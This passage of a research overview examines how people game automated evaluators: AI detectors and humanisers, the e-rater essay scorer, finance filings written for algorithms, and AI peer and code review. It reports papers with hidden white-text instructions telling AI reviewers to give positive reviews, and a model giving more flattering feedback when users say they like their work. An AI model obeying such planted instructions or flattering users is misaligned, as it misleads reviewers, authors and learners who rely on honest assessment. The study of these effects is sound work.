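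The study tested seven AI detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

The two sets of writers differed in more than their first language, but a further test supports the idea that the detectors were reacting to simple wording. The false-alarm rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 11.8% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose to 56.7% after ChatGPT simplified them. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note that most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, already an old model.

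More recent evidence suggests that at least one commercial detector doesn't wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than others. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero's makers gave the researchers free access, though the main results also held with Pangram, another detector. The researchers counted only high-confidence verdicts, so a teacher who acts on weaker ones could see more false alarms. Graduate applicants may also write more varied English than people practising for TOEFL.

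Other old figures also circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports median false-alarm rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. Such rates describe only the tools tested, so a university that uses a different detector needs figures for its own.

Non-native writers may still be at a disadvantage with the newer detectors because they have more reason to ask an AI system for help with their English. In Karr and colleagues' results, this kind of help triggered the flags, even though the detectors had recognised every original text as human-written.

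### Hiding AI use

People who have used AI against the rules have a motive to disguise it. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated, although they had all signed a statement saying they had not used generative AI. Do cites a 2026 survey by HEPI, a higher-education think tank, in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024.

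The admissions office did not run a detector, so applicants only had to satisfy human readers. Using AI improved the essays' grammar, style and clarity a good deal and their substance less, but it still seems to have hurt applicants' chances. For each AI-written essay, they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who had not used AI, or 2.6 points less likely when the researchers also accounted for essay quality. Applicants who used AI may have differed in ways that the application files do not show.

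Where a university does use a detector, students can buy humanisers to get past it. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, points out that some companies sell teachers tools to detect AI text and sell writers tools to disguise or generate it. Humanised text may also serve the reader worse. Writers who used tortured phrases ended up misreporting the science, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether their humanised abstracts still reported it correctly.

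### Honest writers who change their prose

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, a commentary for medical researchers, argues that authors who have used no AI, especially non-native speakers, may force a "human touch" into their papers to avoid a false accusation. This would be gaming, as suppressing a correct warning is, even though these writers have nothing to hide.

Their concern is reasonable even where no software is involved. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate essays and estimate how likely it was that AI had written them. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even among essays of similar quality. Whether AI had actually written an essay had no detectable effect on its rating beyond the effect of the officers' suspicion. Nearly a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human-written, according to GPTZero. The test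 used roughly equal numbers of human and AI essays, so the proportion would be different among real applications.

It is much less clear how many honest writers act on this worry. According to Do, students in the HEPI survey expressed anxiety about false accusations, but this does not show that they rewrote anything. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that fear of bias discourages many academics from disclosing that they use AI. Those academics are a different group because they have used AI, though often for purposes their employers would accept.

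Tabach's experiment comes closest to testing how a threat of detection affects writing. In it, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, and all of them could use a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and the other nine did not. 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

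The warned writers also spent nearly two minutes longer on a typical piece and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot, so they seem to have put more work into the text rather than less. But most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's words almost unchanged, and measures such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary did not clearly differ between them.

The evidence is weak. Tabach calculated about a 1 in 4,000 chance that luck alone would produce such a lopsided result, but the calculation treats the 1,999 judgements as independent when they all concern 41 pieces by 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and without that person's two pieces the figure drops to 52.1%. The study's summary describes the assignment as random, but participants were assigned to the groups alternately, and some dropped out. Nobody measured whether the warned writers made better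 arguments. Because everyone had a chatbot and most relied on it, the experiment provides very little evidence about people who write without one and fear a false accusation.

Those people would also have trouble knowing what to change. A richer vocabulary helped against the detectors of 2023, but in Karr and colleagues' more recent tests, text with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores. These correlations come from human and AI text combined, so they don't show that long words cause false alarms. But they suggest that asking an AI system to enrich the wording, which worked for Liang and colleagues, could now get an honest essay flagged.

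### From detectors to drafts and conversations

Several universities stopped using AI detectors in 2026 but still checked for copied text. Washington State cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February and kept its plagiarism checker. Davis explains that a third of the university's hearings over alleged AI use from 2023 to 2025 had cleared the student because the accuser had only a detector's result as evidence. An instructor can show a hearing a copied paragraph and its source, but Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that an AI detector offers only a probability that nobody can verify.

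Capilano University gave up Turnitin altogether, partly to save money. Mashabane (2026) found in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that some South African universities had stopped using detectors and that many others would not accept a detector's verdict as conclusive. In New York, Turnitin rated an Adelphi University student's essay as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it entirely human. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) reports that a New York court annulled the finding in January.

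*AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026) describes some colleges connecting Turnitin and Pangram to their assignment submission systems so that the tools scan every submission. California State University's campuses paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, according to Local News Matters (2025).

Universities that give up detectors still have to find out what a student knows, and one proposal is to assess how the essay developed. In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) uses a browser extension that shows how a student drafted and revised a document, both in small seminars and in a lecture course with 70 students. This record gives Gortmaker something to discuss with students, unlike a detector's score. Goldbach, whose company sells software for documenting the writing process, argues that a sequence of drafts is the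 one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake.

Other tools already fake keystroke records. Five months before Goldbach's article, Constantin described "autotypers", which enter a finished text into a document over several hours, with typing mistakes, deletions and revisions. A keystroke record is another proxy for thinking, and once a grade depends on it, students have a reason to produce the record without the thinking. Honest students could also feel pressure to change how they write. A student who drafts on paper or dictates an essay and pastes in the result leaves a history that looks suspicious, and may start typing everything into the monitored document to avoid that.

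An unrehearsed conversation about the essay is harder to fake. A student might get a good text from a chatbot and a plausible writing history from an autotyper, but neither will help much when a teacher asks why the third section contradicts the first. For many students, understanding the essay is the quickest way to prepare for that question, and this meets the condition for getting people to study in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour students who think fast and speak easily over those who think slowly and write well. Oral exams also take a lot of staff time. After Washington State dropped its detector, its Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) recorded the concern that some courses cannot cut back on written assignments or move more assessment into the classroom.

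An oral defence can also go wrong if it starts from a detector's result. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* describes a British complaint from July 2025 in which Turnitin had flagged an international student's work. The university called the student to an oral examination without first showing them the evidence.

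## Essay scorers, machine-read filings and AI peer review

An essay scorer is supposed to measure how good an essay is, unlike an AI detector. It relies on features that usually accompany good writing, but a writer can include some of them without writing well.

### Fooling e-rater

The Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, has an essay-scoring program called e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software to submit essays that the program would score too high or too low. According to a summary by NCTE, an association of American English teachers, human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, while e-rater came within a point of the human readers on only 65%. E-rater more often scored essays too high than too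 low. Some essays repeated whole paragraphs or reused key phrases from the question and received its top score of 6 but very low scores from people.

Experts wrote these essays to cause disagreement, so the 65% doesn't describe ordinary essays. But the exercise exposed a weakness that ETS could fix. Later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to a human rater, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues explain in a 2014 chapter of the same name.

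Repetition worked because of how the program calculated a score. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes it as essentially a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is something a program can count, and ETS fitted the weights *w* to human readers' scores for a large collection of student essays. For vocabulary, e-rater used average word length and how rare the words were. For development and organisation, it used the number of sections in the essay and their average length. In the essays ETS collected, students who wrote more probably tended to have more to say. But a student can also raise the count by pasting in the same paragraph again.

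In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, meeting once a week for four weeks, built a program called BABEL to show how far writers could game automated essay scorers. It takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. All of them got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman had made them that long by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter essays.

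Perelman, a long-standing critic of machine scoring, set out to embarrass it. The practice site also left out the human readers who score essays in the real exam. So the result shows that e-rater couldn't tell sense from nonsense, but not that nonsense essays would have got anyone into graduate school.

ETS researchers later taught e-rater to flag BABEL essays. Perelman objects that no student could run BABEL in an exam room, and that the flag would miss a student who had memorised long words and learned to pad sentences. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much those tricks help. An earlier ETS study found that swapping in longer, rarer words raised scores only modestly, but it replaced just 5% of the words in each essay.

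### Memorised sentences

Students can, however, bring memorised text into an exam. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China higher scores than human readers did, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on one of the two essay types. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be the reason. If a student reproduces a well-written passage that only loosely fits the question, a human reader may recognise it and deduct marks, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure.

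TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, a page by a test-preparation teacher, describes how such coaching works. Students learn an opening sentence about physical health with a blank for the topic, because almost any question can be answered with an argument about health. The page puts the gap between e-rater and human scores on the TOEFL at 0.25 points on a five-point scale for Chinese students, and lower for Korean students.

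The gap could also arise without students being coached or writing for the machine. Perelman notes that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the", and suggests that this contributes to the high scores of Mandarin speakers. E-rater is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, and it scores African American students lower than human readers do. To find out how much coaching contributes, a study would have to compare coached and uncoached students who make similar grammatical mistakes.

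Students were already memorising phrases when humans scored their essays. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern because they were reading many essays together. A program that scores each essay separately cannot detect it.

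### Graders built on language models

A grader built on a current language model should detect that BABEL's output is nonsense, because it responds to the meaning of sentences as well as their length. Longer work may still score higher, but the student graders in the caption experiment rewarded length even more than ChatGPT did.

Unlike e-rater, language models can be swayed by what the writer says about the work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Another model judged which feedback was more positive. If the remark made no difference, the feedback given with it would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties.

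| What the user added | Feedback more positive, ordinary model | Feedback more positive, model told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the work | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the work | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A student who practises with a chatbot and mentions being proud of an essay will therefore usually get kinder comments on it. The effect was found in comments rather than marks, and an exam board can keep students' remarks about their work away from its grader. Teachers and students who paste work into a chatbot may add such remarks without thinking. The instruction to put accuracy first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

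### Company reports written for algorithms

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish annual and quarterly reports, and many investors now use software to read them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied whether companies write differently as a result. Its main analysis covers 324,607 reports, with download records from 2003 to 2016.

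The researchers could not observe who read a report, so they estimated machine readership from the download logs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that publishes the reports. If one internet address downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, they counted it as a machine. They measured each company's expected machine readership by how often machines had downloaded its reports over the previous four quarters. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten investors that downloaded the most were hedge funds known for computerised trading, which suggests that the measure identifies investors who read reports by machine.

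Companies with more machine readers published reports that software could process more easily, for example with clearly marked tables. Downloads by people had no such association. Few people would object to this adaptation to machines, since marking a table clearly doesn't change its figures.

Investors' software often estimates how pessimistic a report is by counting negative words. For years the usual list of these words came from a general psychological dictionary compiled at Harvard. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed that almost three quarters of the words it counted as negative in company reports, including "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Their replacement list became a standard tool for investors and researchers, and anyone drafting a report could then look up which words would count against it.

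Cao and colleagues compared how companies with many and few machine readers changed after the list appeared. The logic is a difference in differences:

$$\text{effect} = (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

where *H* is the rate of listed words in the reports of companies with high machine readership and *L* the rate for companies with low readership. Suppose the first group went from 16 listed words per thousand to 14, and the second from 16 to 15. (These numbers are invented.) Both groups might have become more cheerful because the economy improved, so the researchers would attribute only the extra fall of one word per thousand to machine readership.

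After 2011, each additional standard deviation of machine readership was associated with an estimated further drop of about one listed negative word per thousand. The average report contained about 16 per thousand. Words that only the Harvard list counts as negative did not fall in the same way.

### Why the word list probably caused the change

Companies with many machine readers tend to be larger than others, and investors trade their shares more. But a fixed difference between the companies can't explain the result, because the two groups' use of words on the 2011 list, relative to words on the Harvard list, moved in parallel until 2011 and separated afterwards. A general turn towards upbeat writing is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have reduced the Harvard words too. The 2011 list's publication date was close to accidental, since finance papers take about three years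 to get published, give or take nearly two. The list had been circulating in draft since 2009, which would have made the change in 2011 slightly less sharp.

Companies may have used the listed words less because they had less bad news to report after the financial crisis. The words whose use fell most across all companies include "restatement", "restructuring" and "misstatement", which companies have less reason to use when those events are rarer. The result held after the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

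The cuts also matched the companies' incentives. Companies about to raise money from investors cut the listed words more than others did, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that investors could use to judge whole sentences. The researchers found that companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI then reduced the share of sentences that BERT classed as negative.

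Some executives have described doing this deliberately. Luke Ellis, then head of the hedge fund company Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also analysed recordings of investor calls and found that managers at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive. That evidence is weaker because it has no equivalent of the 2011 list to help show whether machine readers caused the difference.

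### Whether investors lost information

Avoiding a listed word can have quite different effects on readers. A restaurant chain might report that its branches stay open late. A program would count that sentence as bad news because "late" is on the list, so changing it to "open until midnight" makes the program's reading more accurate. If the chain changes "sales declined 8%" to "sales were 8% lower", human readers learn as much as before, but the program misses some bad news. If the chain leaves out the fall in sales altogether, both human readers and the program miss it.

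Cao and colleagues' data do not show how often each of these happened. In one version of their analysis, companies with many machine readers used slightly more Harvard-list words after 2011. The researchers think managers were replacing words on the newer list with synonyms from the older Harvard list, which would have removed little information for human readers but more for the programs. They also found that the count of words on the newer list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as expected if companies were choosing words to lower the count. But investors tend to trade on published patterns like this until they disappear, so the count might have become less predictive even if companies had not changed their wording.

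Machine reading also gave investors with fast software an advantage over the rest. This advantage comes from speed and would exist even if companies had not changed how they write. When a report had one standard deviation more machine readership, the first trade that would have been profitable 15 minutes later came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between buying and selling prices widened more after such reports, which usually means that dealers fear trading against someone better informed.

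Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) says some companies now draft reports so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives would prefer not to highlight. An investor who reads only the model's summary could miss that information too. Even if the tool quotes the passages it used, the quotes don't show the investor what it overlooked.

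Upbeat language alone is poor evidence of concealment. *More Than Human*, a study of calls with investors from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated passages were more positive than others but did not appear to help managers mislead. Managers with the strongest motives to mislead used less AI-generated text. A mismatch between the language and the results is a better warning sign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) proposes a score based on cheerful wording alongside poor finances, and on missing performance figures.

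### Papers revised for AI reviewers

A researcher can now have a language model review a draft paper, revise it and ask again, at almost no cost. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 308 researchers who received comments from GPT-4 on their own papers. Of these, 57% found the comments helpful, and 82% found them more useful than comments from at least some human reviewers.

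Neither authors' satisfaction with AI feedback nor a higher score from the same model shows that their papers improved. If the model flags a missing discussion of limitations, the author can add a paragraph of standard caveats or run the missing experiment, and the paragraph is much quicker. A convincing test would randomly assign some authors to revise until an AI reviewer's score rose and give others the same time to revise as they saw fit. Experts would then judge both sets of papers without knowing which was which. If the first group's papers got higher AI scores but no better expert ratings, that group would have been revising for the AI reviewer instead of improving their papers.

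Some authors have tried to sway AI reviewers without revising their papers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 papers, posted online before publication, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The authors had put the instructions in white or tiny type, which a person would not notice but a language model would process. This is clearly gaming, since the research stays the same. It can work only if a researcher reviewing the paper for a journal or conference gives it to a language model.

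Conferences responded with rules for authors and referees. For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, required both to disclose their use of language models and treated hidden instructions as misconduct. Another, ICML, set up one policy that barred referees from using language models and a second that let them use the models to help understand papers and polish reviews. Organisers can search a file for hidden text, but it is much harder to tell whether an author reworked a paper until a chatbot praised it, and harder still to tell whether the reworking did any damage.

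### Referees whose reviews an AI checked

AI critics can also judge referees' reviews. ICLR 2025 received 11,603 papers, and authors at such conferences often complain of vague reviews. Thakkar and colleagues therefore built such a critic and tested it in a randomised trial.

Before reviewing began, they divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. An hour after a referee submitted an eligible review, a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared it with the paper. The system commented on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Referees could ignore the comments, which played no part in decisions about papers and were visible only to the referee and the conference's chairs. The system commented once and never checked the revised review, so referees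 didn't need its approval.

Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out eligible reviews that were already good enough to need no comments. Even if referees had revised none of those, the rate for the whole eligible group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

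| Average number of words | Control group | Eligible for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the review before authors saw it | 7 | 21 |
| In the authors' reply | 807 | 855 |
| In the referee's answer to that reply | 110 | 116 |

Because assignment was random, the 14 extra words in the first row are a fair estimate of how much eligibility for feedback lengthened the average review. Thakkar and colleagues also report that referees who revised after receiving comments added 80 words. But those referees chose to revise, and many had submitted early, so they may already have been more conscientious.

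Two AI researchers compared the quality of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came only from referees who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them, so the result describes a minority of the reviews that received feedback. The revised versions were probably also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length biased people's judgments of reviews.

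In three of the paper's examples, referees responded to the AI in different ways. One had only called an assumption strong. After the AI asked why that mattered, the referee named earlier work that managed without the assumption and explained what the authors could learn from it. A second, who had complained that a method was tested on too few visual tasks, pasted in the AI's two suggested questions word for word. The third had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the AI pointed out that the submission already reported results for one version of Llama, the referee asked about a newer version and a particular dataset instead.

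All three reviews became more specific and would count as acting on feedback. The first clearly improved. The second contained no new thought from the referee about the paper. The third could reflect real curiosity about the newer model, or a reluctance to withdraw a question that the authors had already answered.

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the reviews found more errors in the papers. They designed the system to sharpen points referees had already made and told it not to suggest new ones, so a referee who had missed a faulty proof would have received no help with it. The system rarely commented even on misunderstandings, because it had to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the referee wrong. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. To find out whether such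 feedback helps or distracts referees, researchers would have to use papers with known errors and count how many each group of referees reported.

### When more revision adds little

In a second part of their study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, asked an AI for feedback at least twice and submitted a final version. The AI could advise but not rewrite. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions about style. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every draft from 0 to 5, without information on which version of the AI the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or the last.

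| Version of the AI | Words added | Gain in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People advised by the accuracy-first AI added about eight more words than those advised by the mildly flattering one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But after accounting for first-draft quality, the researchers found no detectable difference in final grades between any of the groups.

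Grades still rose in all four groups after revision, but nobody revised without the AI, so how much it contributed is unknown. The comparison between groups is also too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit from putting accuracy first. The accuracy-first group's final grades could plausibly have been up to 0.18 points better than those of the group with no special instructions, which is more than half of the average gain. The emails were easy, and a language model did all the grading. Participants also had no reward for pleasing the AI, so the study is more informative about the value of extra revision than about people writing to satisfy a critic.

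Writers seeking human approval can also revise heavily without clearly improving the text. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 sessions in which people edited the abstracts of computer science papers, with an incentive to get at least two human reviewers to accept the result. Participants made hundreds of small edits per abstract. The finished abstracts were not clearly better than the originals on automatic measures of qualities such as coherence and sentence structure. Weak passages tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Some of that pattern would appear even if the edits were random, because a passage that scores near the top has more room to fall than to rise.

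## How developers respond to AI code review

The ICLR referees got one round of AI comments, which they could ignore. Programmers may go through several rounds with an AI reviewer, and on GitHub their colleagues can see which comments are still open. Programmers therefore have more reason to resolve the comments, and researchers have a partial record of how they did so.

### One review cycle

Suppose the invoice page loads an invoice and displays it:

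```python
invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
show(invoice)
```

The programmer submits the change, and an AI reviewer comments that the first line will fail if the database is unavailable. The programmer can solve this by telling the customer what happened:

```python
try:
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
except DatabaseError:
    show_error("We can't load this invoice. Please try again.")
else:
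    show(invoice)
```

A programmer in a hurry might write this instead:

```python
try:
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
except DatabaseError:
    invoice = empty_invoice()
show(invoice)
```

The code now handles the error, as the comment asked, but a customer who owes $300 may see a bill for nothing.

Some comments include an edit that the developer can apply directly. The developer can also reply, or close the discussion by marking it as resolved. The AI reviewer may then check the new version, and a colleague approves it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) recommends that developers keep revising until the model suggests no further changes or they reach a limit set by their company, after which someone decides whether a human should also review the change. Under this rule, developers finish sooner if they learn which edits stop the comments.

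A second review can also mislead an author about what an edit achieved. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a replication discussed below, models reviewed some unchanged programs twice. Of 167 programs labelled correct that a model rejected the first time, the same model accepted 28 the second time. If an author had made a pointless edit to one of those 28 between reviews, they might have credited the edit for the acceptance.

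Several quite different responses can leave the same record on GitHub:

| What the author does | Status of the thread | What happens to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that the invoice didn't load | Resolved | Solved |
| Shows an empty invoice | Resolved | Customers may see a wrong bill |
| Adds a check for a failure that can't occur | Resolved | There was no problem |
| Closes the thread without editing the code | Resolved | Remains, if it was real |
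| Repairs the code but leaves the thread open | Unresolved | Solved |

A resolved thread is therefore not evidence that the code had a defect or that anyone fixed one. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing the fault, and mentions tools that now decide automatically whether to close a thread.

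### How often developers resolve AI comments

Cynthia and colleagues collected 54,791 comments by five AI agents in 342 Python projects on GitHub. They excluded two agents that had made 78 comments in total. Of the other 54,713 comments, 39,061 (71%) were marked "resolved" on GitHub. The rate was 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor and 55% for Codex.

AI agents had closed about 1,600 of these threads, so those threads provide little evidence about developers. Developers also sometimes accepted a comment but left its thread open. The researchers read a sample of 470 unresolved threads in which developers had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Fixed".

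A ready-made edit was the best predictor of whether developers would act on a comment. They acted on 75.5% of comments that included one and 64.6% of those that didn't. After accounting for features such as length and clarity, the researchers estimated that an edit multiplied the odds of action by 1.62, which would raise a 64.6% rate to about 75%.

The multitask model predicts this effect because accepting a one-click edit takes the author almost no effort. Another possible explanation is that AI reviewers attach edits mainly to simple problems. The record would look the same whether a ready-made edit freed the author to think about the rest of the change or let the author clear the comment without thinking. The measured features also explain little. Given one comment that developers acted on and one that they didn't, the researchers' statistical model would correctly identify the one they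 acted on only 58% of the time.

Developers also acted more often on comments about documentation, structure and style (74%) than on comments about whether the code worked (67%). They may prefer easy repairs, or comments on how code works may be wrong more often. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. It studied replies to CodeRabbit and found that developers rejected about 36% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional problems as invalid, compared with 25% of those on maintainability.

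The dates that Cynthia and colleagues give cannot all be right. They say they collected the data in early 2026, from projects with at least one pull request created after December 2024. They also say they analysed only pull requests created up to December 2023, to leave a year for discussions to finish. But GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in February 2025, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026). "December 2023" may be a slip for December 2025. If so, the last discussions had a few months at most to finish, and developers may have closed some of the unresolved threads after the data was collected.

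### Why other studies report different rates

Cynthia and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study by Goldman and others in which 60% to 70% of AI comments went unresolved, roughly the reverse of their own result. Other studies are just as far apart, partly because they count different things:

| Where | What the researchers counted | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| One company's review bot | Comments that developers accepted | 73.8% |
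| GitHub: Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Threads marked as resolved | 71% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments that later code changes dealt with | About 40% |
| GitHub: CodeRabbit | Replies that accepted the comment | 36.4% of comments with replies |

The first row comes from *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), which says that developers accepted and implemented the comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* describes the same 73.8% only as resolved. The Google figure comes from *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), which compared versions of each file to see whether the code had changed in response to the comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* also looked for code changes, and found that 16 AI review tools varied widely in how often their comments led to any. Differences in definition can't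 explain the whole gap, because the tools, years and kinds of comment also differ.

The CodeRabbit figure is the hardest to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in 239 projects, but developers had replied to only 31,073. They accepted 36.4% of those, rejected 56.3% and asked a colleague about most of the rest. Nobody knows what happened to the other 301,620, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if developers ignored them all, to about 94%, if they silently acted on them all.

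The method also overstates how many replies were rejections. A language model classified most of the replies, and it was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly accepted the comment or called in another person. A reply asking CodeRabbit to explain its comment would therefore have counted as a rejection.

Even so, the data contain 17,500 replies that the researchers classed as rejections, and Google's developers apparently left more than half of AutoCommenter's comments without a matching code change. Developers clearly don't just do what an AI reviewer tells them, but its comments may still shift their effort, because a developer who reads a comment, decides that it is wrong and explains why has spent time on the issue it raised. At the company with the review bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the bot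 was introduced, though it fell by about half in one project.

### Why developers reject comments

In the CodeRabbit data, developers most often rejected a comment because they thought it described a problem that did not exist.

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
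| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In the 470 threads that Cynthia and colleagues sampled, 112 comments objected to something the developers had done deliberately, 67 were incorrect, and another 12 missed an existing fix. One developer replied, "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." A developer who followed the agent's comment would have added a redundant check.

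Knowing the project seems to help developers reject an AI reviewer's comments. The most active developers cited a deliberate design choice as their reason for rejecting the comment in 29% of the threads they answered, compared with 17% for less active developers. Less active developers accepted the comment more often (32% against 19%). They may have received better comments or found it harder to tell when the AI reviewer had misunderstood the project.

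A comment can also be reasonable when its proposed edit is useless. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit warned that errors from failed requests could go unhandled because a function did nothing about them. Its proposed edit logged the error and then raised it again, so any program that had failed to handle the error before would still fail to handle it. The developer declined the edit because the software was only a prototype. If the developer had applied it and replied "fixed", the study would have counted the comment as accepted.

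As with suppressed warnings, these reasons come from people defending their own code, and neither study tested whether the comments they rejected were right.

The share of replies accepting CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. Better comments probably explain some of this, since a shrinking share of the rejections were of invalid suggestions. But acceptance would also rise if developers became more willing to do what the tool said.

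### What obeying false alarms would cost

Field data rarely show whether a comment was correct, so researchers also test AI reviewers on programs with known defects. Jin and Chen reported in 2026 that language models rejected many correct programs, and rejected even more when asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. In November 2026 Farrag repeated the study with six newer models and checked the labels marking which programs were correct.

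| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, scored the same way | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After Farrag's audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After further checks of the labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For one of the three collections of programs, the original checking code never ran the tests, so any program that loaded passed. Even after the audit, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that still counted as correct. Many of the rejections that had looked like false alarms were right. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The correction is also a reason to treat the 43.3% in the CodeRabbit data cautiously, since developers can be as wrong as a benchmark about whether their code works.

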